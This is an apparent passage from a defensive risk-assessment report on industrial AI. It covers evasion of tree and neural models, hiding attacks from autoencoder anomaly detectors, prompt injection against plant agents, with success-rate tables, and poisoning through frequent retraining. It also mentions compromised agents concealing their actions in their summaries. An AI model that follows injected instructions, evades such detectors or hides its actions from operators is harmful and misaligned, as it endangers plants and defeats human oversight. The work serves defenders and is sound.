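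Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, show how tree-based models can seem safer than they are. They averaged each model's accuracy as the permitted change to every input rose from zero to 0.3 standard deviations. On data about phishing websites, XGBoost scored 0.98 against an attack called ZOO, almost the same as its accuracy without an attack. Running ZOO for ten times as many steps made no difference. ZOO estimates slopes by making small changes to the input and observing the output, so it fails when those changes leave the output the same.

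Square Attack doesn't need a model's gradients. It makes random changes to the input and keeps those that help the attack. With only 150 queries per input, it reduced XGBoost's score on the phishing data to 0.36. A random forest held up better on that data, at 0.79, but scored only 0.18 on a set of network traffic, so its robustness varied widely between the two tasks. All these figures come from single runs.

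A neural network scored 0.61 against a white-box attack on the phishing data. XGBoost faced a different attack, so the scores can't be used to judge which model is safer. The network was also less accurate before the attack, at 0.86 compared with 0.98 for XGBoost.

A fairer comparison applies one attack to every model. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues did this in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) with XGBoost and two deep models for tables. They trained a substitute network on each model's outputs, built the attack on the substitute, then used it against the original model. In most settings the attack did more damage than random noise of the same size. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compared XGBoost with one of these deep models, TabPFN, on about 49 datasets. TabPFN was more accurate on clean data and, on average, under eight kinds of interference. Several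 of these corrupted the examples the models learned from, which is closer to poisoning than to evasion.

Results on power-system data are also mixed. Anthi, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Cybersecurity Defences in Industrial Control Systems*, trained tree-based models to detect attacks on a small test grid from 128 measurements and log entries. Their attacker had the training data but not the model, and developed the attack against a neural network instead. The random forest missed 44% of the altered attack records at the most damaging setting but only 5% at another, and its overall score improved at most of the settings the researchers tried.

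An attacker who couldn't test the settings in advance might therefore have made the intrusion easier to detect. The size of the effect is also uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. It reports that the random forest's score fell from 0.67 to 0.57, which is 10 percentage points, but describes the fall as 16 percentage points.

The evidence doesn't support a lower rating for tree ensembles as a class. Musser and colleagues also argue that deep learning's weaknesses are not different in kind from those of older machine-learning models. People may still use the rule of thumb partly because deep networks often process images or long stretches of sensor data, which give an attacker many more inputs to alter. If so, the number of inputs an attacker can alter is a better basis for a rating than the model's depth.

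### Hiding an attack from an anomaly detector

An attacker trying to evade an anomaly detector is already interfering with the process and wants the readings to look normal. Many such detectors use an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its own input. If it has been trained only on normal operation, it reproduces normal readings well and abnormal ones badly. The detector raises an alarm when the difference between the readings and their reproduction exceeds a threshold.

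*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) tested how well an attacker could fool such detectors, using data from a simulated water network and from WADI, a physical water-distribution testbed in Singapore. The table gives the results for WADI, which had 82 sensors. Recall is the share of attack readings that the detector flagged, so lower recall is better for the attacker.

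| What the attacker does | Recall |
|---|---|
| Makes no attempt at concealment | 0.68 |
| Knows the detector and alters 4 sensors | 0.12 |
| Doesn't know the detector and alters all sensors | 0.31 |
| Doesn't know the detector, and can read and alter only one controller's sensors | 0.45 |
| Replays old readings from all sensors | 0.07 |
| Replays old readings from one controller's sensors | 0.64 |

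The result for four sensors is worrying because an attacker could control that many by compromising a single controller or gateway. The attacker would also need full knowledge of the detector, which is harder to get. But when the attacker could alter every sensor, recall fell by more than half even without that knowledge.

The black-box attacker trained their own autoencoder on recorded normal traffic and used it to make abnormal readings look normal. Sixteen hours of recordings were enough. They never had to query the detector, so they avoided failed queries that could raise an alarm. On the simulated data, the same method also worked against LSTM and CNN detectors, so changing the type of network would not have stopped the attack.

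Replaying old readings was the simplest attack and worked almost perfectly when the attacker controlled every sensor. On the simulated network, replaying fewer than 40 of the 43 variables generally made the detector raise more alarms than no concealment, because the old readings didn't match the live ones. But when the replayed sensors all belonged to one controller, the detector's recall fell from 0.60 to 0.36. A plant therefore can't rely on mismatches between sensors to expose an attack if related sensors report through the same controller.

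Models tied to physical equations make contradictions between sensor readings explicit. In a water tank, for example, inflow minus outflow has to equal the change in stored volume. If an attacker falsifies only the level reading, a simple calculation can detect the mismatch. But an attacker who controls the level sensor and both flow meters can make all three false readings agree.

A detector that checks sensor readings against physical equations should lower the likelihood rating if the plant reads the related sensors through separate controllers or networks, but hardly at all if one gateway carries all the readings. The experimental evidence for this is thin. Erba and colleagues note that researchers have evaded detectors based on control theory in autonomous vehicles, so physical equations alone don't make a detector safe.

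### Why laboratory results can overstate the risk

Many experiments let the attacker change every input independently, which a real process may not permit. Nassiri and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own attack on network traffic and describe the result as a weakness of the model, not proof that anyone could generate such traffic. Rajhans and Khawarev make a similar point, noting that the number of packets limits the number of bytes. In a plant, pressure, flow and pump speed constrain one another in the same way. An attack that ignores those constraints may mislead the model with readings that no working pump could give.

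Noise gives limited protection. In the linear example, random errors changed the total by about 0.05, while the attacker's changes moved it by 0.5. Noise protects more when the attacker has to change the physical scene, for instance by marking a product, because the lighting, angle and distance then vary and the attacker can't control each pixel.

An attack on a maintenance model also has to keep working. Suppose a model issues a forecast every day for 30 days before a failure, the attack hides the problem on 90% of days, and a single warning triggers an inspection. If each day's result were independent, the attacker would have only about a 4% chance of staying undetected for all 30 days. A method that works one day will often work the next, so the real chance is higher, but still below the 90% that a laboratory might report.

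Redundant sensors and separate alarms, such as a vibration switch that shuts down the turbine at a fixed limit, can stop an attack that has completely fooled the model. But alarms help only if people respond to them. When Erba and colleagues ran their detector live on the testbed, it raised two ten-minute false alarms in seven hours of normal operation. At that rate, operators would see about seven a day and would probably start to ignore the alarms.

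### Why they can understate it

Laboratory tests often use only one attack, but a real attacker who fails can try another. XGBoost scored 0.98 under one of the two attacks and 0.36 under the other. Poorly chosen attack settings can be similarly misleading. When Rajhans and Khawarev varied the step size of an iterative attack on a neural network, the network's score on traffic data ranged from 0.78 to 0.67, so a tester who used only the smallest steps would have overestimated its robustness.

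Attackers can also adapt to a defence. If a plant adds a detector in front of its forecasting model, an attacker who learns about it can look for changes that fool both. In the live test on the water testbed, for example, the researchers designed false readings to pass the detector and hid all five process manipulations they tried.

Average results also hide weak spots. Even if an attack works on only 5% of machines, an attacker who can choose among 100 machines would have about five suitable targets.

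Experiments usually measure an attack on one model, but vendors sell the same model to many sites. If an attacker needs six months to develop an evasion attack against a monitoring product, and 200 plants run identical copies, that is less than a day of work per plant. The attacker could also buy the product and practise on it without risk. Musser and colleagues observe that attacks may not carry over well when organisations adapt a central model locally. A plant that trains the vendor's model further on its own machines may be a harder target, although the results on transfer show that small differences between models offer only partial protection.

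### What adversarial training buys and costs

The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which engineers generate misleading inputs, label them correctly and add them to the training data. The model then learns to give the right answer for such inputs.

The benefit of adversarial training varies widely. In Rajhans and Khawarev's tests, it raised the neural network's robustness score by 0.08 to 0.12 but reduced its ordinary accuracy by 2% to 4%. For XGBoost on phishing data, the score against Square Attack rose from 0.37 to 0.76, with almost no loss of accuracy. The random forest's robustness score on the same data fell slightly, from 0.77 to 0.72. The researchers thought the added examples were too extreme for a model that was already fairly robust.

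Training a model against one kind of change can also leave it more exposed to others. Kantchelian and colleagues trained boosted trees on more than 11 million misleading images, each with up to 28 altered pixels. The retrained model was the most robust of all their models when they measured the size of a change by the number of pixels altered, but it was easier to evade than before by their other three measures. In a plant, a model hardened against an attacker who fully controls a few sensors might become more vulnerable to one who alters every reading slightly.

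Erba and colleagues argue that adversarial training doesn't apply to an anomaly detector that learns only from normal operation, since the defender has no examples of attacks to alter. Nafez and colleagues partly solved this for images by distorting parts of normal pictures to create artificial defects, then training their PatchGuard model on those. On MVTec AD, it scored 71.1% under attack, far above the other models.

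However, PatchGuard scored only 88.1% on unaltered images. A standard model that scores 99.6% ranks a good item above a defective one in about 0.4% of comparisons, while PatchGuard does so in about 12%. A factory's inspections would be less accurate every day with PatchGuard, and the factory would benefit only if somebody attacked the camera. Unless an attack is fairly likely or very dangerous, the factory would probably do better to protect the camera's data link and keep the more accurate model.

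Gungor and colleagues tried to avoid this trade-off by using a detector to choose between two models, a standard one for normal readings and an adversarially trained one for suspicious readings. This made their forecasts up to 64.6% more robust than standard training alone, but the method depends on the detector. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) instead uses a certified defence for anomaly detection, which mathematically guarantees that no change below a stated size can alter the answer. The guarantee is valuable if that size matches what an attacker could do at the plant, but it does not cover larger changes.

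### Tests to use instead of a rating by class

A plant can learn much more by testing a copy of its own model than by looking up the model's class. *ReLATE+* (2025) offers a useful pattern, because it evaluates every combination of model and dataset against several white-box and black-box attacks. The tests should run offline, on a copy that includes the software that scales and filters the readings. They should cover the following:

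1. **Realistic access.** Let the testers alter only the inputs that an attacker could reach by a known path, such as the sensors behind one gateway. Repeat the test for each important path.
2. **Several attacks.** Include at least one that doesn't need gradients, and one by testers who know about the plant's defences. Otherwise a good result may only mean that the attack was unsuitable.
3. **Random noise of the same size.** Nassiri and colleagues used this as a control. If noise does as much damage as the attack, the model is fragile even without an attacker, and the plant should fix that first.
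4. **A substitute model.** Build an attack on a model trained with data from similar machines, or on another site's copy of the same product, and see whether it transfers.
5. **Physical limits and alarms.** Reject readings that the process could not produce, and leave the plant's usual cross-checks switched on.
6. **The harmful outcome.** Measure how long a real fault stays hidden or how many defective items pass. Report the worst machine as well as the average.

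Suppose a plant normally gets 30 days' warning of a bearing failure. If testers who control one gateway can delay the warning by at most a day, assessors can lower the likelihood rating for evasion through that gateway. If changing four sensors removes the warning, they should raise the rating, whether the model is a deep network or a set of decision trees.

Inspection models also need testing under ordinary changes in the factory. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025) recommends checking them under changed conditions and with noisy training data, because good benchmark scores often don't carry over to real production lines. If a new lamp is enough to make a model miss defects, an attacker may be able to cause the same failure without access to the model's parameters.

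If there are no test results, assessors should give linear models, tree ensembles and deep networks the same starting rating. They can then raise the rating if an attacker could alter many inputs at once or obtain an identical copy of the model, and lower it if independent sensors would contradict the false readings.

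## What does a language model or an AI agent add?

If a plant's AI includes a language model, attackers can target it with ordinary sentences. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents it consults as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably tell instructions from information. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, planting instructions in a work order, manual, log or email. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agent security, attributes the problem to this unclear boundary between data and instructions.

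In direct prompt injection, the attacker is a user of the system and types in the malicious instruction. In indirect injection, the user is honest and makes a legitimate request, but material the model looks up contains the malicious instruction. *AgentVisor* (2026), which proposes a defence, assumes that the attacker can alter only the inputs the model receives, not the model itself, its standing instructions or its tools.

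Indirect injection matters more than direct injection to most plants, because outsiders seldom have an account on a plant's AI assistant but can often send the assistant a document. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) also reports a higher average success rate for indirect injection (27.1%) than for direct injection (5.7%) in a competition with about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models.

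### How it differs from falsifying sensor readings

To mislead a forecasting model through its sensors, an attacker has to reach the sensors or their gateway, and usually has to calculate which changes will matter. Prompt injection needs no mathematics, and the attacker may never touch the plant's network, because staff bring in the text containing the malicious instructions as part of their normal work. An air gap doesn't prevent this, since staff can carry the text across it in a supplier's manual on a USB stick.

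Attempts also take little time or effort. Querying a model that issues one forecast an hour can take weeks, but anyone can send ten emails in a few minutes. If the plant uses a commercial model, the attacker can open an account and practise on the same model. CISA notes that developers usually build some randomness into language models, so a text that fails once may work the next time. The attacker can also reuse the text on other targets. Anthropic's *System Card* for its model Claude Fable 5.1 gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, which could compromise any AI agent that summarises those inboxes.

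The attacker has some disadvantages. They often can't see whether an attempt worked, and they may not know which tools the agent has or how the plant labels its pumps. A failed prompt injection also leaves readable evidence, whereas a slightly altered vibration reading looks like any other.

### What the model reads and what it may do

A prompt injection causes harm only if the attacker's text reaches the model, the model follows it, and nothing stops the result. The last condition depends mostly on how much authority the plant has given the model.

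| Deployment | Example | What an injection could cause | What could still prevent harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers questions | An engineer asks what a manual says about a seal | A wrong or incomplete answer | The engineer's own knowledge, or the manual itself |
| Advises operators | The model drafts work orders or suggests settings | A plausible but harmful recommendation, or a missing warning | An operator who checks the advice against another source |
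| Acts through tools | An agent orders parts or changes a pump's settings | Any action that its permissions allow | Limits enforced outside the model, and physical safeguards |

Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone sends malicious text to a plant's agent this year, and a 5% chance that the agent follows it. If the agent can change settings and nothing else prevents the change, the likelihood of a harmful change is 0.5%. An operator who catches 90% of bad changes lowers it to 0.05%. If the agent instead reads only documents written by the plant's own staff, and the chance of malicious text reaching it falls to 0.1%, the likelihood is 0.005% even without the operator. Restricting what an agent reads can therefore reduce the likelihood more than supervising it does, although many useful jobs for an agent involve outside documents.

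Permission to read can also be dangerous when combined with permission to send. An agent that can open process drawings and send emails gives an attacker a way to steal the drawings, even if the agent has no connection to a controller.

When several agents work together, assessors have to consider their combined permissions. *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) describes attacks on a simulated team of robots directed by language models. Injections reduced the number of tasks the team completed and triggered harmful actions, sometimes by robots that the attacker had not targeted. In some cases the compromised agent passed the harmful action to a teammate and still finished its own job. Giving each agent its own model call reduced the spread, but the researchers got around this through the agents' shared memory. An agent with read-only access therefore deserves a higher rating if it can write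 to the memory of an agent that operates machinery.

### How often injections succeed

The largest recent test of indirect prompt injection is a competition that the AI security firm Gray Swan ran with AI developers and government institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Attacks succeeded against all 13 models tested, at rates per attempt from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

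The researchers describe their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn, not an estimate of how often attacks happen. Participants could see the conversation they were attacking and knew exactly what action they had to trigger, which a real attacker would have to find out. But the attempts include participants' early drafts, so an attacker with a tested attack should succeed more often than the average attempt.

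Models' capability and robustness were only weakly correlated, so a plant can't assume that a model that scores well on engineering questions will also resist prompt injection.

The next table adds results for specific Claude models, taken from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the technology news site VentureBeat and Anthropic. The figures for Opus 4.6 and later models are for the models without the extra safeguards against injection that Anthropic can add.

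| Model | Test | Success per attempt | At least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan's strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% within 100 attempts |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 attempts |
| Opus 5 | Mixed tasks, fixed set of attacks | 0.4% | 4.8% within 15 attempts |
| Fable 5.1 | Mixed tasks, fixed set of attacks | 0.1% | 1.0% within 15 attempts |
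| Fable 5.1 | Graphical interface, attacks optimised for the test | 0.07% | 2 of 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each |
| Fable 5.1 | Coding, attacks optimised for the test | 56.9% | 38 of 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each |

On the same fixed set of attacks, Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust model from another developer, failed 9.2% of the time within 15 attempts. Most others failed 24% to 53% of the time. The choice of model can therefore change the likelihood of a successful attack by more than a factor of ten.

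The attacker's method matters even more. In coding tasks, 15 attempts from the fixed set of attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 only 0.3% of the time, but an automated attacker trained on the test scenarios succeeded in more than half of its attempts. Anthropic considers this attacker to have a large advantage over a real one, who doesn't know the target system in advance and risks detection with every attempt. That is fair, but a determined attacker could build a copy of a widely sold maintenance agent and train against it. A low success rate for known attacks is therefore good evidence about the risk from opportunists, but a poor basis for estimating the risk from a state.

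Safeguards around the model made attacks succeed less often but did not always stop them. When Anthropic added software that inspects incoming text for injected instructions, the trained attacker's success rate in coding fell from 56.9% to 12.8%, but at least one attack still worked in 36 of the 40 scenarios. For agents that browse the web, with a further filter that blocks dangerous actions, none of the 1,100 attempts succeeded, although those attacks had been developed against an older model.

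Anthropic's filter for cybersecurity content weakened security in the coding test because it passes some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. All the trained attacker's successes against Fable 5.1 came from answers that Opus 4.8 gave, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A plant should therefore test the whole service it buys, since the model named in the contract may not answer every request.

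### Many attempts

The formula for combining attack paths also works for repeated attempts. If each of *n* independent attempts has the same chance *p* of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 0.5% per attempt, 100 attempts give a 39% chance of success and 1,000 give more than 99%. An agent that reads every incoming email could receive 100 attempts in a day.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts are not. For Opus 4.5, it predicts a 38% chance of success within ten attempts and 99% within 100, while The Decoder reports measured rates of 33.6% and 63%. A likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If attacks never succeed in four scenarios out of ten, the average success rate cannot exceed 60%, however many attempts are made. Assessors should use a measured rate for many attempts where one exists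 and treat the formula's result as an upper limit, except against attackers who learn from their failures.

Assessors should also specify whether they are estimating the chance that an attacker compromises at least one plant or the chance that a particular plant is compromised. If an attacker sends one email to each of 1,000 plants and each email has a 0.1% chance of working, the attacker has about a 63% chance of compromising at least one plant. The likelihood for any particular plant is still 0.1%, and at that success rate it rises only if the plant receives more attempts.

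Detection limits the number of attempts. If a plant using Opus 4.5 noticed the attack and blocked the sender after ten attempts instead of 100, the measured rates suggest that the attacker's chance of success would fall from 63% to about 34%. This works only if somebody reviews the warnings and the attacker can't switch to another address.

### Tests in industrial settings

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (Watson, Bücheler and Richards, 2026) tested injections in industrial paperwork. The researchers asked five language models to produce documents such as maintenance work orders, quality-control reports and summaries of chemical hazards. Injections succeeded in 65.1% of the 3,000 trials that included one. The success rate was 10.7% for a Claude model, 55.8% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and between 83.8% and 89.7% for three small open-weight models.

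The results for small models matter because a plant can run such models on its own computers. If an on-site model reads outside documents, assessors shouldn't lower the likelihood rating for prompt injection just because the model runs inside the plant.

In half the trials, the researchers added the injection to the end of the request, which an outsider usually couldn't do. Injections hidden in a source document succeeded 57.0% of the time, compared with 73.2% for those added to the request. The 57.0% rate is a better guide to the risk from a supplier's paperwork.

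The most effective injections told the model to replace true information with false information. These worked in 97% of the work-order trials, in all the trials with GPT-4o and in 45% of those with Claude. Watson and colleagues suggest that such an instruction looks like the corrections users often ask for. Injections that told the model to omit something worked in only 27% of work-order trials but in 78% of quality-control trials. The quality-control result is troubling because a reader can easily overlook that a defect has been left out.

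The study used invented documents and counted an attack as successful if a known sign of it appeared in the output. It didn't test whether an engineer would have noticed the attack. Most of the models were small or old by late 2026, so the overall 65.1% is weak evidence about current frontier models. A dishonest supplier can also print a false pressure limit in a data sheet without any injection, so a plant needs an independent source for important values whichever model it uses.

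There is less evidence about agents that can operate equipment. In *From Prompt to Plant Shutdown*, veganmosfet (2025) connected an AI assistant to a mock-up of a Siemens supervisory system and let it read and write control values. Hidden instructions caused the assistant to interact with the system in ways the user had not intended. In a later experiment, *Models, Agents and Prompt Injections* (veganmosfet, 2025) tested several models with a similar target, and all of them failed to resist the attack. These demonstrations show that such an attack is possible, but they give no success rate for a real plant, where interlocks and fixed limits might reject the command.

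### Safety decisions and supervised use

CISA and its partner agencies say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT. Their main reason is that a language model can produce a plausible but false answer even without an attacker. Prompt injection, which they list separately as a cybersecurity risk, is a further reason.

Even the best rates in the table are poor by the standards of plant safety. With a graphical interface, Fable 5.1 failed twice in 2,800 attempts. At that rate, someone who tried once a year would succeed about once in 1,400 years if nothing else stopped the attacks. On ISAGCA's example scale, that is still "possible", and a hundred attempts a year could make a successful attack "likely" or even "certain".

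The agencies accept AI under human supervision. They argue that operators supply context the system lacks, catch its errors and keep the skills they will need in an emergency. If a system only gives advice, they suggest putting its recommendations through the plant's existing process for approving changes. If AI updates control logic, they want checks such as safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to create points where a person can intervene.

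This supports advisory use, since a model can search manuals and draft work orders without permission to change anything. It gives less support to using an agent that asks an operator to approve dozens of actions a day. Dziemian and colleagues point out that a compromised agent may hide what it has done or invent a believable reason for it, and that its logs are often too long for a person to check. In most of their scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final reply concealed it. An operator who reads only a compromised agent's summary may therefore miss the attack.

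Approval works better if the operator sees the exact command, the current value and the document that prompted the change, displayed by software the agent can't alter. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) combines human approval with fixed rules outside the model and taint tracking, which labels untrusted data and follows it through the system. A rule could then prevent anything derived from an outside email from changing a pump's speed. Where engineers can specify the limit in advance, such a rule is better than approval alone, because the wording of a prompt injection can't change it and it doesn't depend on an operator staying alert.

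### When to raise or lower the injection rating

Assessors should raise the likelihood rating as soon as an agent gains permission to write to a plant system or starts reading a new source of outside text. Either change can happen through a routine software update, for example if a supplier lets its maintenance assistant open email attachments. Assessors should also raise the rating if the plant's own testers can trigger a harmful action using documents that an outsider could realistically submit.

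News about attackers mainly affects the estimated chance of an attempt. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools to target AI agents through indirect prompt injection. This justifies a higher likelihood rating for agents that read public web pages or unsolicited email, but only a small increase for one that reads internal maintenance logs. A confirmed injection against an industrial agent would justify a much larger increase, especially if the plant uses the same product.

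Removing write access is the strongest reason to lower the rating for physical harm, provided no other agent or script automatically carries out the model's suggestions. Limiting the agent to documents from known authors also helps, although those authors may include a contractor who writes work orders. A failed attack by skilled testers is stronger evidence for a lower rating if they knew the system's defences and had hundreds of attempts.

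A new model version should trigger a new test, whatever its developer reports. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding test but was easy to attack through a graphical interface. Fable 5.1, when it faced attacks optimised for the test, resisted them far better in the interface than in coding. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so a plant whose supplier switched to the new version that day can no longer rely on its old test results.

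## Does frequent retraining make an attack more likely?

When a plant retrains its own model, its old test results become unreliable, just as they do when a supplier installs a new version. Each retraining also gives an attacker a chance to poison the next version, but more chances don't always make an attack more likely. Moving from quarterly to weekly retraining can raise the yearly likelihood of an attack about tenfold or leave it unchanged, depending on what the attacker controls and how long the poison lasts.

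### What an attacker could influence in each cycle

| Step | What the plant does | What an attacker could influence |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Gathers new readings | The readings, or the physical conditions that the sensors measure |
| Selection | Removes abnormal data and chooses a period to learn from | The stored data, or the rule for what counts as abnormal |
| Labelling | Matches readings with maintenance or inspection records | The records, for example by listing a failed bearing as healthy |
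| Training | Runs the training code, often starting from the previous model | The code, its settings, the order of the data or the starting model |
| Testing | Checks the new version on data it hasn't learned from | The test data or the pass mark |
| Release | Puts the new version into service | The model file or the approval |

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) distinguishes between permission to write to the training data, which lets an attacker change old records, and permission to append to it, which only lets them add new data. Append permission is much easier to get. Anyone who can tamper with a sensor has it, because the plant collects that sensor's readings automatically.

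The steps also differ in how long an attack lasts. Changing the training code or lowering the pass mark affects every later version until somebody notices, while an attacker at a sensor may have to keep falsifying readings for weeks. ETSI recommends handling retraining data with as much care as the original training data. This is good advice because plants often check the first dataset by hand, then let later ones enter automatically.

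### Why poisoning can resemble drift

Plants retrain their models because the process changes. Bearings wear, cooling water is warmer in summer, and a new product may need a different pump speed. *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2020) gives the example of an industrial boiler whose fuel feed isn't standardised, so engineers retrain the model that predicts its mass flow. The paper also cites a study of two datasets recorded at different times on the same testbed. The process had drifted so much between the recordings that a detector trained on the older data was useless on the newer data.

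Retraining is meant to let a model adapt to gradual changes in its data, but a patient attacker can imitate those changes. If a vibration sensor's readings rise by 1% a month, those readings alone can't show whether the machine is wearing out, the sensor is losing its calibration, or someone is training the model to treat strong vibration as normal.

Other evidence can sometimes distinguish real drift from poisoning. Real drift usually has a physical cause that engineers can look for, and it often affects several related measurements. Poisoning affects only what the attacker can reach, and it has to move the model towards a particular harmful result. However, Kravchik and colleagues point out that related sensors often share a location, a supplier and the same protection, so one attacker may be able to falsify all of them. A reading from a handheld vibration meter is therefore better evidence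 than one from a second sensor on the same gateway.

Plants usually keep readings that trigger an alarm out of the training data. This stops an attacker from adding extreme values, but not from adding values just inside the alarm limit and waiting for retraining to move it.

### Slow poisoning over weekly retraining

*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) showed how this works on an anomaly detector for internet backbone traffic. The detector learned the few patterns that explained most of the variation in traffic and flagged anything that didn't fit. Its operators retrained it every week on the previous week's data, after removing the anomalies it had detected.

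The simulated attacker wanted to send a flood of traffic along one route without setting off the detector. They first added smaller amounts of traffic to that route, so the detector learned that large swings there were normal. Moderate amounts were enough to make the detector perform little better than guessing.

In the Boiling Frog version of the attack, the attacker started with very little extra traffic and increased it over several weeks. This hid the final attack as well as the faster method did and needed far less added traffic, but it took longer. Frequent retraining helped the attacker because each retrained model accepted slightly more added traffic than the last. If the operators had retrained once a year, the same number of steps would have taken years.

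The researchers also built a more robust detector, using statistics that are less affected by extreme values. The median is a simple example. If nine readings are 10 and one is 100, the mean is 19 but the median is still 10. Their detector performed almost as well as the original on clean data and far better on poisoned data. A plant can use similar methods, but they work less well if the attacker supplies most of the data, because the false readings then determine the median too.

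### How far an attacker can move a model

Kloft and Laskov worked out limits for a simpler detector. It stores the average of past data points and raises an alarm if a new point is more than a fixed distance, the radius, from that average. The attacker adds points just inside the boundary, on the side nearest to the harmful point they want the detector to accept. Each added point pulls the average slightly in that direction, and the boundary moves with it.

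Suppose the attacker supplies all the new data. If the detector remembers only *n* points, then after *i* attack points the average has moved by

D = *i*/*n*

where D is measured in radii. If the detector never forgets anything, the shift is at most

D = ln(1 + *i*/*n*)

With *n* = 1,000, an attacker needs 3,000 points to move the forgetful detector's average by three radii, and at least 19,000 to do the same to the one with a long memory. A long memory is therefore a strong defence, but it makes the detector slow to adapt to real changes, which defeats the purpose of retraining.

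The limits are much tighter if the attacker supplies only a share ν of the new data. The forgetful detector's average shift then cannot exceed ν/(1 − ν), however long the attack continues.

| Share of new data the attacker controls | Largest average shift, in radii |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 |
| 10% | 0.11 |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 1.00 |
| 100% | No limit |

By the same reasoning, retraining frequency matters most where one source dominates the data, as a single gateway can when each machine has its own model. Suppose each retraining replaces all the data. An attacker who controls 10% of it moves the average by 0.1 radii in the first cycle and by a total of 0.11 after the second, and further cycles add almost nothing. An attacker who controls all of it moves the average a full radius every cycle, so 52 cycles allow 13 times as much movement as four.

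These limits depend on honest data continuing to arrive around the original average and on the detector accepting it. If the boundary moves far enough, the detector starts to reject honest data, the attacker's share of the accepted data rises, and the shift accelerates. The proposed remedy is for operators to monitor the false alarm rate and, if it passes a set level, stop updating and restore a safe version.

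In tests with ten days of real web traffic and 20 kinds of software attack, the attacker needed to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the data for poisoning to succeed. These theoretical limits were accurate. For the attack with the 15.2% limit, poisoning failed at 14% and succeeded at 16%.

A plant shouldn't treat 5% as a safe share, because the share an attacker needs depends on how far the harmful state is from normal. In these tests, every attack was within 0.18 radii of the boundary. An overflowing tank may be much further from normal, while a slightly worn bearing may be closer.

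### Poisoning a water-treatment detector

Kravchik and colleagues tested poisoning on recordings from SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant in Singapore. They used detectors based on autoencoders, which raise an alarm when they can't reproduce the readings accurately. The attacker controlled one water-level sensor and wanted to report a false level, so that a tank would overflow or run dry. By falsifying the sensor's readings in small steps between retrainings, the attacker trained the detector to accept a final false level that it would normally have flagged.

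The researchers tried seven such attacks. With their simpler method, all seven succeeded against a detector that examined two time steps at once, after one to 11 poisoned samples. Against a detector that examined 30 time steps, six succeeded, after five to 39 samples.

The researchers retrained the detector after each poisoned sample, so the number of samples is also roughly the number of retraining cycles a gradual attack would need. At one sample per cycle, 39 samples would take nine months with weekly retraining and almost ten years with quarterly retraining. Five samples would take five weeks or 15 months. This is the best evidence that retraining frequency matters for industrial detectors, but it is indirect because nobody appears to have published a comparison of the same plant model on two retraining schedules.

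The attacker in these tests knew the detector's parameters and its retraining schedule. An attacker who doesn't know the schedule can space the false readings further apart than the longest retraining cycle they consider plausible. Keeping the schedule secret would therefore delay the attack but not prevent it. During a longer attack, however, ordinary changes in the process can undo the poisoning, and operators have more time to notice it.

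The experiments also used recorded data, so the process couldn't respond to the false readings. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) later tested poisoning on a simulated chemical process, where the controller acts on the sensor readings. If a false level reading makes the controller open a valve, flows and pressures change elsewhere, and those changes can expose the attack or make it less effective. The attacker needed two extra neural networks to predict these changes.

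This probably makes sensors used for control harder to poison than sensors used only for monitoring. A vibration sensor that feeds a maintenance forecast may have no effect on the process, so nothing else in the plant would contradict a slow change in its readings.

In the 2020 experiments, some defences also made poisoning harder with little harm to detection. When the detector examined longer sequences, the attacker needed more poison, and the detector's overall score fell by only 2% to 4%. A stricter alarm threshold made several attacks fail, and on this dataset the threshold could be cut to a quarter of its default without causing false alarms. Running two detectors with different sequence lengths seemed to work even better, though the researchers tested this only on artificial signals. For the larger of two attacks, the attacker needed eight poisoned samples against the first detector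 alone, five against the second alone and 62 against both together.

### What the number of cycles does to the likelihood

The formula for repeated attempts also applies to retraining cycles. If the *n* cycles in a year are independent and each has the same chance *p* of putting a poisoned model into service, the chance of at least one poisoned model is

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each poisoning lasts for one cycle, the expected share of the year spent under a poisoned model is simply *p*, because more cycles also means shorter ones. At *p* = 1%, the results are:

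| Cycles per year | Chance of at least one poisoned model | How long each poisoning lasts | Expected share of the year under a poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | A year | 1% |
| 4 | 3.9% | Three months | 1% |
| 12 | 11.4% | A month | 1% |
| 52 | 40.7% | A week | 1% |

The chance of at least one poisoned model is the right figure if a brief poisoning can do the damage. For example, an attacker with a backdoor in a model that controls a turbine may need only an hour and can choose when to act. For that attacker, moving from four retraining cycles to 52 makes success about ten times as likely.

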